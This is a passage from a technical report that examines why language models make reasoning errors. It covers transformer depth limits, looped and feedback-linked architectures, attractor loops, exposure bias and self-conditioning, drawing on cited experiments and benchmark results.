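On four hops, every model scored at or near chance. We would expect this decline if models run out of layers, but longer chains also give them more facts to get wrong. Greenblatt also asked models to add up several separate facts, which they can look up in parallel. They did better than on chains of the same length, but by less than Greenblatt had expected. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from recalling several facts at once rather than from using them in order. Gemini's scores are less certain than the others because its reasoning cannot be switched off, so Greenblatt had to use a workaround.

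Appending the numbers from 1 to 300 as meaningless text after the question raised Gemini's two-hop score from 46 to 60 percent. Extra tokens give a network more positions for parallel computation but no more layers, so the longest chain of computation from question to answer stays the same. Gemini must therefore already have had enough layers for the questions it answered correctly only with the added text. Greenblatt also gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables containing all the facts it needed. When the prompt repeated the tables and the question, Claude solved every two-hop and three-hop problem and more than 75 percent of the four-hop problems.

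In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani wrote 24 prompts and estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can manage four or five reasoning steps without writing them out, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one prompt, the model has to recall the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname and name the element with that atomic number. Astra was right in all 20 attempts and Sol in 30 percent of its attempts. When the prompt identified Belgrade only as the last capital city down the Danube, Astra's accuracy fell to 70 percent and Sol's to zero.

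Subramani describes Astra as a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before giving an output, and suspects that the looping accounts for much of the improvement. Subramani says OpenAI instead attributes Astra's ability to reason without written steps to greater intelligence. The two models probably differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot show which explanation is right. But Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-4 shows how much scores had already risen before Astra.

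### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Mathematical proofs can establish what a better-trained transformer could do, which experiments on particular models cannot. In 2023, the computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that in one forward pass, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can compute only functions in a class called TC⁰.

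These are the functions that a particular kind of shallow circuit can compute. The circuit consists of simple gates, such as an AND gate, which outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, and a majority gate, which outputs 1 if most of them are. A longer input may require more gates side by side, but their number can grow no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, and the number of gates in a row stays the same. A transformer has a similar limit, because a longer text gives each layer more to do in parallel but does not add layers.

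Most researchers believe this rules out some problems that need many steps in sequence. *Turbo Connection* (Tang and Lu, 2026) gives the example of deciding whether an arbitrary set of grammar rules permits a given sentence. The claim depends on the unproved but widely accepted conjecture that some problems a computer can solve in reasonable time cannot be solved with very little memory.

A shallow circuit can add two numbers of any length. A column receives a carry if some column to its right produces one and every column in between passes it on, and the circuit can check all these possibilities at the same time. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) therefore goes too far in saying that transformers with a fixed depth cannot add numbers with many digits. The theorem also concerns inputs that grow without limit, so it does not imply that a network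 with dozens of layers lacks the depth for a puzzle with nine squares or a question about a car wash.

Enough written steps remove the limit. Yuan and colleagues explain that a chain of thought proportional in length to the input is enough to recognise any regular language, which is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can identify. More generally, T written steps let a fixed transformer simulate any circuit with T gates, because it can write the output of one gate at a time and look back at earlier outputs to compute later ones. The limit then applies only between one written token and the next. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, a 2026 paper, gives an algorithm that calculates an upper bound on how many sequential steps a network can perform between readable outputs.

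### Eight bits in three layers

Even in a single pass, the model does not always need a later layer for each update to the state. One example is parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The obvious method is to read the string from left to right and switch between "even" and "odd" at every 1. For eight bits, this takes eight updates, and by Mozer and colleagues' argument, each update needs a later layer than the last.

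They point out that a transformer can instead combine bits in pairs. The first layer computes the parity of each pair, writing 1 for odd and 0 for even. The second layer combines these results to get the parity of each group of four bits, and the third does the same for each group of eight.

```
Input      1 0   1 1   0 1   0 0
Layer 1     1     0     1     0
Layer 2        1           1
Layer 3              0
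```

The result is 0, which is correct because the string contains four 1s. Each extra layer doubles the length the network can handle, so n bits take about log₂ n layers. Twenty layers would handle more than a million bits.

This works because the network can combine two updates before it knows the state they apply to. Two switches cancel out, whether the count was even or odd beforehand. Many other problems have this property. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2025 that transformers with a number of layers proportional to log n can recognise any regular language in strings of up to n symbols. In the sliding puzzle that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed, a piece's position is its starting square plus the sum of its moves, and attention could add these up in parallel. Mozer and colleagues also note that a model can track each object separately instead of updating the whole situation at once. Their original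 argument holds only for updates that have no such shortcut.

However, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Tang and Lu fine-tuned Qwen 3 1.7B on strings of up to 70 bits, which need only seven rounds of pairing. It reached 53.78 percent accuracy, barely better than guessing. With added connections from later layers to earlier ones, it reached 100 percent. The original network probably had enough layers for the pairing method, so the added connections seem to have made a solution easier to learn rather than made one possible. Tang and Lu trained for at most three passes through the data and adjusted the original weights only in a restricted way, so longer or less restricted training might have succeeded without the added connections.

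### From a limit to an error

A missing path can therefore contribute to errors even on problems that a transformer could solve without it. But the theory is then harder to test, because it no longer predicts that any particular short problem is impossible for a transformer. To attribute an error to the missing path, we need evidence that the right information was present in a later layer and that making it available earlier would have changed the answer. Back-patching provides such evidence for some ambiguous words and two-hop questions, but nobody has provided it for the contradictions that models make in a long chain of thought.

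The "bank" error has become rarer in newer models, but Mozer and colleagues still regard it as a sign of a basic limitation, which could persist even as its effects become rarer. In a smaller version of Gemma 2 with 26 layers, the deadline came at about layer 10 instead of layer 20, so a deeper network may have more layers in which to reach the right meaning. Better training could also help by getting the network to settle on a meaning sooner.

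Models can also avoid tracking the state, because attention can retrieve an earlier fact directly without carrying it forward through every step. Mozer and colleagues give this as one reason transformers work so well. In the number-guessing game, for instance, a model can look back at earlier replies instead of maintaining a range of possible numbers in its layers.

This is why the argument is least able to explain the contradictions that look most like the result of missing feedback, such as Claude's seventh move in the sliding puzzle or Gemini's incompatible replies in the guessing game. In both cases, the relevant fact had already returned to the first layer as text, so a path from later layers would have supplied information that the model already had and did not use.

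## Does adding such a path remove the errors?

If the lack of a feedback path causes these errors, adding one should reduce them. Researchers have built several kinds of transformer with such a path, and many score at least slightly higher than ordinary transformers of the same size. Higher scores alone don't show that feedback reduces these errors, because the designs differ in what they send back, and most of the tests measure something other than contradictions or sensitivity to wording.

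### Two kinds of path

In a looped transformer with three layers and two runs, the vectors pass through layers 1, 2, 3, 1, 2 and 3, so layer 1 processes layer 3's output on the second run. The other design runs each layer once per token, but layer 1 also receives layer 3's output for the previous token.

Suppose a ball is hidden under one of three cups, and each token describes one swap of the cups. Suppose also that one layer can work out the effect of one swap, and that the network processes the swaps in order instead of combining them in pairs. The table shows the earliest place where the ball's new position can appear.

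| After swap | Three layers, run twice | Three layers, linked to the next token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run 1, layer 1 | Layer 1 |
| 2 | Run 1, layer 2 | Layer 1 |
| 3 | Run 1, layer 3 | Layer 1 |
| 4 | Run 2, layer 1 | Layer 1 |
| 6 | Run 2, layer 3 | Layer 1 |
| 7 | Nowhere | Layer 1 |

In the looped network, all the tokens go through the first run together, then through the second. The second run acts like three extra layers on top of the first, and the ball's position moves up through them until none are left. More runs only delay this problem. With the link, the position returns to layer 1 before every swap, so the network can follow any number of swaps. Mozer and colleagues therefore argue that a link to the next token can keep track of a changing situation indefinitely, while looping cannot.

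The link makes training slow. An ordinary transformer can process a training text of 1,000 tokens all at once. With the link, layer 1 cannot start on the second token until layer 3 has finished with the first, so the network must process the 1,000 tokens one after another. Mozer and colleagues argue that any design that avoids this waiting must give up some ability to update a state, though not necessarily all of it. They point to a version of DeltaNet, a network that carries a summary of the text forward within each layer. Developers can train it in parallel, yet it can express computations that an ordinary transformer cannot. The link adds little time when a model generates an answer, since the model writes one token at a time anyway. Mozer and colleagues therefore suggest training an ordinary transformer first and adding the links later.

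### Links added to finished models

Tang and Lu added 15 to 45 links from later layers to earlier ones in Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, a design they call Turbo Connection. Each link multiplies the later layer's vector by a learned matrix and adds the result to the earlier layer's output. The matrices start at zero, so the altered model at first behaves exactly like the original. To save time, the program processes four tokens at once, and each token receives vectors from the token four positions earlier. The comparison models were trained on the same examples and had about as many adjustable weights, but no links.

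All the models had to answer immediately, without a chain of thought. There were three tasks: finding the parity of strings of up to 70 bits, evaluating expressions with up to 30 single-digit numbers modulo 10, and solving the school math problems in GSM8K. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and with the links.

| Model | Parity | Long arithmetic | School problems |
|---|---|---|---|
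| Llama 3.2 1B | 92.9 → 100 | 38.2 → 42.7 | 7.2 → 8.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4 → 100 | 48.3 → 51.9 | 23.9 → 24.8 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 53.8 → 100 | 36.1 → 45.8 | 15.9 → 20.3 |

The links helped most on parity, where carrying a running result from one token to the next is natural, and least on the school problems, as we would expect if Mozer and colleagues are right. The links also seem to have changed the method the models learned. When Tang and Lu trained the larger Llama on strings of at most 10 bits, the version with links stayed perfect on strings of up to 30 bits, while the ordinary version did much worse on the longer strings.

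Still, both Llama models got about 90 percent on parity without any links, so the ordinary Qwen model's near-chance score was not typical. The gains on school problems are also small. If Tang and Lu used the standard test of 1,319 questions, the larger Llama answered about 12 more questions correctly, which could be due to chance.

One of their experiments is more relevant to the errors this report covers. They had a small Llama model write chains of thought, then trained models, some with links and some without, to read each chain and give the final answer. The links raised the score from 31.0 to 34.0 percent on one collection of mathematics problems, from 36.5 to 37.0 percent on GSM8K and from 2.0 to 4.5 percent on competition problems. Tang and Lu suggest that the linked models verified the written steps and corrected mistakes. But these models could also have improved by solving more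 of the problems themselves, and the scores don't measure how many faulty steps they repaired.

### A link through the middle layers

In *T^2MLR*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) added a single link, usually within the middle of the network, where earlier research places most of the abstract reasoning. At each token, a learned gate takes the vector that a later middle layer produced for the previous token and mixes it into the input of an earlier middle layer. To keep training parallel, they first run the whole text through the network without the link, then shift the results along by one token and feed them in. They repeat this for 16 rounds, each of which lets information travel one token further. This approximates what the network would compute if it processed the text one token at a time.

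Their main test of state tracking resembles the cup trick with five objects. The input gives a code word for each of the 120 possible orders of the objects, followed by up to 32 rearrangements. After each rearrangement, the model has to output the current order and its code word. Cai and colleagues compared three small four-layer networks: an ordinary transformer, a transformer with the link, and an LSTM, an older design that carries a state from token to token but has no attention. The linked transformer was almost perfect on sequences of the same length as those in its training. The other two failed to learn the task, even with more than twice as many training steps.

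This test is the closest to the sliding puzzle in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost a piece. But a four-layer transformer that combines rearrangements in pairs can follow only 16 of them, so the ordinary network was too shallow for the longer sequences. A commercial model has many more layers. Claude also wrote down the board after each move, whereas these networks had to keep track of the order internally.

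The effect was much smaller on general benchmarks. Cai and colleagues trained models with about 135 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of text and averaged their scores on seven tests. The best linked model scored 44.1 percent, an ordinary transformer 42.8 percent and a transformer that ran all its layers twice 43.0 percent. About 40 percent of the linked model's gain over the ordinary one came from WinoGrande, a test with two options per question. The ordinary model scored 48 percent on it and the linked model 52 percent, both close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

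The results for mathematics are more convincing. Cai and colleagues added the link to a finished model with 1.7 billion parameters and trained it further on mathematical reasoning. It then scored 39.9 percent on GSM8K and 18.0 percent on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems. Without the link, the same model scored 35.8 and 12.8 percent after the same further training.

However, the link made pretraining two to four times slower. When Cai and colleagues trained an ordinary 135-million-parameter transformer for as long as the linked model, it could overtake the linked model on the general benchmarks. On those benchmarks, at least, more training was a good substitute for the link.

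### A loop that never goes back

Developers have built looped transformers on a larger scale. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe two earlier examples in *Loop the Loopies!*. Ouro has up to 2.6 billion parameters and runs its layers four times, and Huginn has 3.5 billion and runs its recurrent part 32 times. The researchers argue that it is unfair to compare such models with ordinary ones of the same size, because running a network N times takes about N times as much compute in training. By this reasoning, Huginn should be compared with an ordinary model of about 112 billion parameters.

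Gao and colleagues' own model, Loopie, has 20 billion parameters, of which about 2 billion are active for any one token. It runs every layer twice, a number they chose because the benefit of further runs diminished quickly. They compared Loopie with an ordinary model of 30 billion parameters, choosing Loopie's dimensions so that a training step took about the same time for both. Loopie did about 1.4 times as much computation per token in its main layers but used the hardware more efficiently. It was behind for roughly the first 600 billion tokens of training and ahead from then until the comparison ended at 800 billion.

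Loopie's success is weaker support for layer feedback than it seems. Ouro and Huginn run through a stack of layers and then repeat it, in the order 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. Loopie repeats each layer immediately, in the order 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, so nothing from layer 3 reaches layer 1. Gao and colleagues trained a smaller model in both orders. Loopie's order did slightly worse at first but did better after about 1.2 trillion tokens. If looping helped mainly by returning late conclusions to early layers, we would expect the other order to do better. But the tests were eight general benchmarks, including school science and common-sense questions, and the result could be different on tasks where early layers need conclusions from later ones.

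None of these comparisons measures how often a model contradicts itself between written steps or changes its answer when the question is reworded. GPT-6 Astra may provide some indirect evidence, if Subramani is right that it is a looped transformer. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the top score on Humanity's First Exam but still fails 7.6 percent of the families. If OpenAI kept the same design, looping has not eliminated such errors, though it may have made them rarer.

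### Does the loop settle?

Adding a path back can also make a network worse. Tang and Lu tried stronger and weaker links on the small Llama model, which scored 93 percent on parity without any. With strong links and tokens in groups of eight or sixteen, its score fell to 51 percent, about the same as guessing. Weaker links raised the score to 99 percent. Tang and Lu suspect that the strong signals from later layers destabilised training. A loop can also be unstable when the trained network is in use, so we need to ask whether these loops are self-stabilising.

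A rule that halves a number and adds 1 turns 0 into 1, then 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, getting closer to 2. Starting from 5, it gives 3.5, 2.75 and 2.375, also approaching 2. The rule leaves 2 unchanged, which makes 2 a fixed point. It is also an attractor, because other numbers move towards it. A rule that multiplies by 1.5 and subtracts 1 has the same fixed point, but it makes small errors grow, turning 2.1 into 2.15 and then 2.225.

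In *Solve the Loop*, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) built language models around attractors. An ordinary transformer proposes an output vector, and a second, usually smaller network revises it repeatedly, taking the original proposal as an additional input each time. The second network runs for as many rounds as it needs, up to a maximum, and stops when a revision hardly changes the vector. The model uses this settled vector as its output. An ordinary looped model has a limited number of runs, so it may stop before it settles, and it tends to do worse if it runs for longer than it did in training.

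An attractor model with 770 million parameters outperformed an ordinary transformer with 1.3 billion parameters trained on twice as many tokens. A version with 27 million parameters, trained on about 1,000 examples, solved 91.4 percent of a set of extremely hard sudokus. Sudoku suits a loop because a digit that looks right at first may later clash with another. But sudoku is a narrow task with fixed rules, so success at it is only weak evidence that a loop would fix contradictions in ordinary reasoning.

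Training also made the loop largely unnecessary. The model's first proposal moved closer and closer to the fixed point, until Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad could remove the repeated revision from the finished model with little loss. In this case, the loop helped mainly by improving training, which counts somewhat against the view that a network needs a path back while it is answering.

A settled answer can also be wrong. The halving rule leads to 2 from any starting point, even if the number we want is 3. In *Right Direction, Wrong Step*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an extra run brings a looped model closer to the right answer by measuring the probability that Ouro and Huginn gave to the correct answer before and after that run. For the smaller Ouro model, a fifth run lowered this probability on 364 of the 500 MATH-500 problems.

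Ouro normally stops after four runs, so the fifth took it beyond its intended range. But Huginn normally does 32 runs, and its twentieth also lowered the probability on 203 of the 500 problems, though the average effect was slightly positive. Guo and colleagues measured probabilities with the correct text supplied, so these figures do not show how often an extra run would turn a right answer into a wrong one.

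Some of the harmful runs went too far in a useful direction. If a value is 1 too high and a correction subtracts 2.2, the value ends up 1.2 too low, further off than before. A quarter of that correction would leave it 0.45 too high. Guo and colleagues found this pattern in 179 of the smaller Ouro model's 364 harmful runs. In four sets of questions, applying a quarter of the correction turned 72 to 83 percent of such cases into improvements.

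However, overshooting accounted for at most half of the harmful runs in each of the nine main combinations of model and task, and for only 1.4 percent in one of them. The other harmful runs were not heading towards the right answer even at the start. How much a run changed the model's internal state or output was also a poor guide to whether it helped. Looping a model until it stops changing therefore does not ensure that its errors have been corrected.

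Whether a loop settles also depends on training. In *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026) compared CODI and COCONUT, two methods that let a model reason for several steps by feeding back its final vector instead of writing tokens. Both used GPT-2, a small early language model. With CODI, the vector tended to change less with each step, but with COCONUT the changes grew sharply partway through. This growth disappeared when training tied each internal step to a written step of reasoning. The size of the changes is only a rough measure of stability, but the two systems have nearly the same architecture, so the difference probably comes mostly from training.

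### Why tokens can be safer than vectors

Designs that feed back vectors are meant to get around how little information a token can carry. But Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* that this limit also gives the token loop an advantage. Their model alternates between writing text and reasoning in vectors. When it reasons in vectors, it writes nothing, and a small adapter converts the final vector into the next input.

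When a model writes a token, its next input is always a vector from a fixed vocabulary used in training. A mistake can change which token comes next, but the input is still one of those vectors. If the model instead feeds a vector back directly, that vector can differ slightly from any it was trained on. The next vector is then likely to be inaccurate too, and the errors can build up over tens or hundreds of steps.

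Rounding has a similar effect. Suppose a system repeatedly passes on the number 3, and each step adds an error of 0.1. Without rounding, the number is 4 after ten steps. If the system rounds to the nearest whole number after each step, it gets back to 3 every time. But a single error of 0.6 turns 3 into 3.6, which rounds to 4, and from then on the system passes on 4 just as reliably as it passed on 3.

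The token loop likewise removes small errors in the vectors but preserves any error large enough to change the token. When Claude wrote that Snake moved left to position 6, the 6 was as familiar an input for the next step as 5 would have been. Tokens therefore keep the form of a model's input stable but don't make its reasoning correct.

Zou and colleagues reduced the drift by training the model on vectors it had produced itself. This raised the score of a model with 14 billion parameters on MATH-500 from 73.8 to 84.2 percent, about the same as the 83.8 percent for a model trained to reason only in text. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 88.2 percent. When the researchers replaced each vector with that of the nearest token before feeding it back, the score fell by only one point, and a smaller model's fell by two. The model apparently made little use of information that a token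 could not carry. However, Zou and colleagues had trained the model's vectors to resemble those of tokens, so a different system might make better use of the extra capacity.

### How much does the architecture explain?

The experiments with links make the architectural explanation hard to dismiss. Networks with a path to the next token learned parity and the rearrangement task, which similar networks without one learned poorly or not at all. The improvement on MATH-500 suggests that such a path can also help with less artificial problems. An ordinary transformer therefore seems to have a handicap when it has to update a state without writing it down.

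Contradictions in a chain of thought differ because the model has written the state down. A link could still help by making a fact in the text easier to use, or by letting the network carry a more reliable picture of the board alongside the written one. But the results so far give us little reason to expect it to prevent a move like Claude's. The link could equally carry forward a wrong picture, which could get worse with each token if the loop is unstable.

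A more direct test would further train two copies of one finished model for the same amount of time, one with links and one without. Both would then solve newly invented sliding puzzles in writing, and researchers would count lost pieces and impossible moves as well as correct solutions. If the copy with links made far fewer of these errors, the missing path would be a much better explanation for them. If both copies improved equally, the extra training would be the more likely cause of the improvement.

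The effect of wording needs a separate test, because a feedback path could help with the car-wash question only if a later layer represents the need to bring the car.

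## Does teacher-forced training leave a model unable to recover from its own mistakes?

A model may also fail to correct its mistakes because it was never trained to. In teacher-forced training it sees only correct prefixes, but in use it has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. If exposure bias is the cause, the model lacks a chance to learn from the consequences of its own output, and developers could provide that by training the same network differently.

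### What a low loss leaves out

Pretraining adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss. For a text with tokens x_1 to x_T, the loss is

L = −[ log p(x_1) + log p(x_2 | x_1) + … + log p(x_T | x_1, …, x_{T−1}) ],

where p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) is the probability the model gives to the token that really comes next, based on the real tokens before it. When the model generates text, it draws each token from p( · | y_1, …, y_{t−1}) instead, where the y's are tokens it has already written. The loss contains no term for how well the model continues after a wrong y.

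Suppose a model adds the numbers from 1 to 10 in writing, one at a time, and this takes 142 tokens. Its average loss is 0.01 per token, so it typically gives the right token a probability of about 99 percent. That sounds nearly perfect, but the chance of getting all 142 tokens right is only

0.99¹⁴² ≈ 0.24.

If the model writes 16 instead of 15 after the fifth number, every later total will be 1 too high, and it will answer 56 instead of 55. The training loss would not measure the effect of the mistake on later lines, because in training the next line always starts from 15.

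If a model has probability e of making an error at each token, its chance of writing T tokens without an error is (1 − e)^T. At e = 1 percent, this chance halves about every 70 tokens. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has used this formula to argue that models that write one token at a time cannot stay correct for long. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but points out that it assumes errors are independent, equally likely at every position and impossible to repair.

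Errors may instead cluster, as they do on Humanity's First Exam. If three in four problems have no risk of error and the rest have a 4 percent risk per token, the average risk is still 1 percent, but the model solves about 75 percent of the problems. The formula also counts every departure from the reference text as an error, even though "adding 6 gives 21" is as good as "15 + 6 = 21".

Recovering from mistakes matters even more. Miranda suggests treating the model as either on or off track, with some chance of getting back on track at each step. The table shows how likely the model is to be on track after 142 tokens if it has a 1 percent chance per token of going wrong.

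| Chance of repairing an error, per token | On track at the end |
|---|---|
| 0% | 24% |
| 1% | 53% |
| 5% | 83% |
| 10% | 91% |

The chance of success keeps falling towards zero as the text gets longer if errors are never repaired, but levels off if they are repaired at any steady rate. Miranda proposes testing which formula better fits systems that combine a model with a proof checker, but reports no results. We can therefore conclude little from the 24 percent figure until we know how often a model repairs its errors.

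### When one slip ruins the rest

Researchers met this problem in imitation learning, where a machine learns by copying an expert, before it came up in language models. If a self-driving car trained only on recordings of a good driver drifts to the edge of the road, nothing in its training shows it how to get back, because the good driver never drifted there.

In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a limit on how bad this can get. Suppose the learner makes a mistake with probability ε per step in situations the expert would encounter, and each bad step adds at most 1 to its loss. Over T steps, its expected loss exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The bound grows with T² because the learner has T chances to make a first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to T steps.

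With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, a learner that recovers at once makes 0.1 bad steps on average, while one that never recovers makes about 5. Over 200 steps, the first average doubles to 0.2, but the second rises to about 19.

The bound describes the worst case, and later work shows how to avoid it. In 2011, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell had the learner act for itself and asked the expert what to do in the situations it reached. When the learner also trains on those answers, its total error grows only in proportion to T, provided a single mistake is not too hard to undo. In 2024, Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra proved that, under certain conditions, plain imitation can also avoid the quadratic growth if it uses the logarithmic loss L, as language models do.

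The loss is a sum over tokens, but it can achieve this because adding the logarithms of the token probabilities gives the logarithm of the whole text's probability. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, use this to argue that teacher forcing is not biased in principle. A model that reached the lowest possible loss would generate whole texts with the same probabilities as the training data, and would rarely get into situations it had not seen. Real models fall short of this, and small shortfalls add up. In the addition example, a shortfall of 0.01 per token comes to about 1.4 over the whole text.

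### A plan the model never learns

The compounding argument assumes that training has at least produced a model that usually predicts the next token correctly. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, show that teacher forcing can fail before that point. Their example is a simple path-finding task on a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Several arms lead outwards from a central point:

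```
4 ← 9 ← 3 ← 7 → 5 → 1 → 8
```

The model receives the arrows in random order, followed by the starting point, 7, and the goal, 8. It has to write the path, which is 7, 5, 1, 8. Working backwards makes this easy, because only 1 leads to 8, only 5 leads to 1, and 7 leads directly to 5.

In training, however, the model predicts the third point with the correct second point already in its input. After 7 and 5, it only has to find the arrow that starts at 5, and it can find the next point the same way. It never needs to use the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

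The cheat works at every step except the first, where the model has to choose between 3 and 5. To choose correctly, it has to trace the whole path back from the goal, and only the loss on this one token now trains it to do that. A procedure that gets all but one of the backward steps right does no better than guessing, so training can't build on partial success.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models on 200,000 such graphs, each with its own numbering, and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. They also tried two changes to the training. In one, the model wrote the path backwards from the goal. In the other, they replaced the correct prefix with meaningless tokens, so the model had to predict every point from the graph alone. The table gives the percentage of paths that GPT-2 Large got entirely right. Path lengths include the starting point.

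| Graph | Teacher forcing | Path written backwards | No correct prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 5 points | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 arms of 20 points | 49.2 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 arms of 5 points | 19.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 arms of 5 points | 10.3 | 99.8 | 97.8 |

With ordinary teacher forcing, the model did no better than picking an arm at random. When Bachmann and Nagarajan started it on a random arm, it followed that arm to the end almost every time, whether or not the goal was there. Errors barely compounded. When the researchers gave a smaller model the correct first step, its accuracy stayed high even on paths of 40 points.

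Checking and backtracking can help a model that usually gets the next step right, but this model had not learned how to choose an arm. The network could solve the problem, since it did so once the training changed. Mamba, a design that carries a running summary of the text instead of using attention, failed at the same task in the same way. As with the reversal curse, the order of the training text determined what the models learned.

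The result is hard to extend to current systems. Bachmann and Nagarajan tested only small models, and they say it is unclear whether the failure affects ordinary text. They suspect it affects stories, because an author may plan the ending before the opening, while a model can learn to predict the ending from everything before it. The follow-up study *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) found that models can learn the path-finding task with teacher forcing when the task is set up differently, so teacher forcing is not the only cause. A reasoning model can also write the backward path in its chain of thought before answering, which turns the hard version of the task into the easy one.

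### How much do a model's own words harm it?

Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, argue that a model trained only on correct prefixes never learns to recover from failure. Once it goes wrong, they expect it to build on the flawed text until its logic collapses. They did not measure this, and the first careful measurements suggested the opposite.

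Tianxing He and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM on Wikipedia articles, then had each model continue passages of real text and passages it had generated itself. If exposure bias were serious, the continuations of real text should have been much better, and the gap should have widened as the passages got longer. But real text improved the scores by only about 1 percent, and the gap stayed about the same from 20 words to 60.

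Human raters also noticed little difference. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated the quality of continuations at an average of 3.61 when the preceding 60-word passage was real text and 3.59 when the model had written it. Ratings for how well the continuation fitted the passage differed by about 3 percent, partly because the model's passages were worse.

The models even recovered from deliberate damage. When He and colleagues shuffled all the words in a passage, the text that followed was worse at first but improved as the model wrote more.

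However, the scores mainly measured how much the output resembled real articles. A model can recover its grammar and style without correcting a wrong date of birth. An article can also continue in many acceptable ways, unlike a running total, which has only one right value. These results show that a model's writing need not deteriorate after an error, but they provide little evidence about whether its reasoning recovers.

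### Errors that invite more errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested a task with a single right answer at every step. They gave models a dictionary that assigned each of its common words a number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the user named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested, had less than a 50 percent chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake when it had to answer directly.

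Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on, whereas the simple formula assumes a constant e. The cause could have been the growing length of the conversation or the growing number of the model's own mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100.

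With a history free of errors, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still almost perfect on turn 100. The more errors the researchers planted in the history, the less accurate the models became. Sinha and colleagues use the term self-conditioning for a model's tendency to make more errors when its context already contains its own errors. Larger models were more accurate in long conversations, but their size did not reduce the effect of planted errors.

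Relying on wrong totals doesn't explain this, because Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. A model that accepted 16 in place of 15 would still have scored full marks for adding 6 and writing 22. The planted errors must therefore have led to new mistakes in addition or in looking up words.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models were continuing the pattern in their context. In ordinary text, a page full of wrong sums is more likely to contain another wrong sum than a page of correct ones. If this is right, the models had correctly learned how texts with errors tend to continue, and this led them to make more errors after their own mistakes. In the usual account of exposure bias, by contrast, a model fails because errors are unfamiliar.

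Reasoning models behaved differently. When Qwen3 models wrote a chain of thought, their accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern and more likely to solve the task. But the software had also removed their reasoning from earlier turns, and their new reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers, so they may have stayed accurate by ignoring the errors rather than recognising them.

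Hiding earlier turns helped the other models too. When Sinha and colleagues gave a Gemma 3 model only its most recent turns, it kept going for longer. This works for a running total, where only the last value matters, but it would fail in a task that depends on something from much earlier. Similarly, Li, Li and colleagues found that removing a model's earlier replies helped with some tasks but hurt with programming.

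Asking the models to check their previous total before each step worked less well. Gemma 3 models did better at first, but checking used up their context sooner, and then their accuracy collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

The running-total task is artificial, so Sinha and colleagues also read records of failed attempts at more realistic tasks, including online shopping and household chores in a simulated home. They judged that 20 to 48 percent of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. One shopping agent, for example, kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These are rough estimates, because an agent can repeat a bad plan for other reasons, such as not knowing a better one.

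The best models of 2025 could work for a long time without an uncorrected error. GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80 percent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. If GPT-5's uncorrected errors were independent, it made about one per 10,000 additions. A model that had a 1 percent chance of error on each addition and couldn't correct its mistakes would almost never have reached the right total.

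### Small models that copy large ones

Exposure bias should be worst when a model learns to reason entirely by imitation. Developers often train a small model on worked solutions from a larger one, a process called distillation. The small model is trained only on the larger model's text but has to continue its own when it answers.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, looked for this bias in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they had trained on solutions from Qwen3-32B or GPT-OSS-120B. They compared the next-token probabilities it gave after its own text with those it gave after the larger model's text. The difference grew as the solutions got longer, which they interpret as a sign of accumulating errors. But two correct solutions to the same problem also diverge when they use different approaches, so the measurement does not show how much of the difference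 came from mistakes.

The larger model had a similar problem with the small model's text. Developers can have the small model write its own solution and then use the larger model to calculate the probability it would have given each token. Given the small model's text so far, the larger model consistently assigned lower probabilities to the tokens the small model had chosen, which discouraged those tokens without clearly indicating a better continuation. A larger model that has rarely encountered such flawed reasoning may not be able to correct it either.

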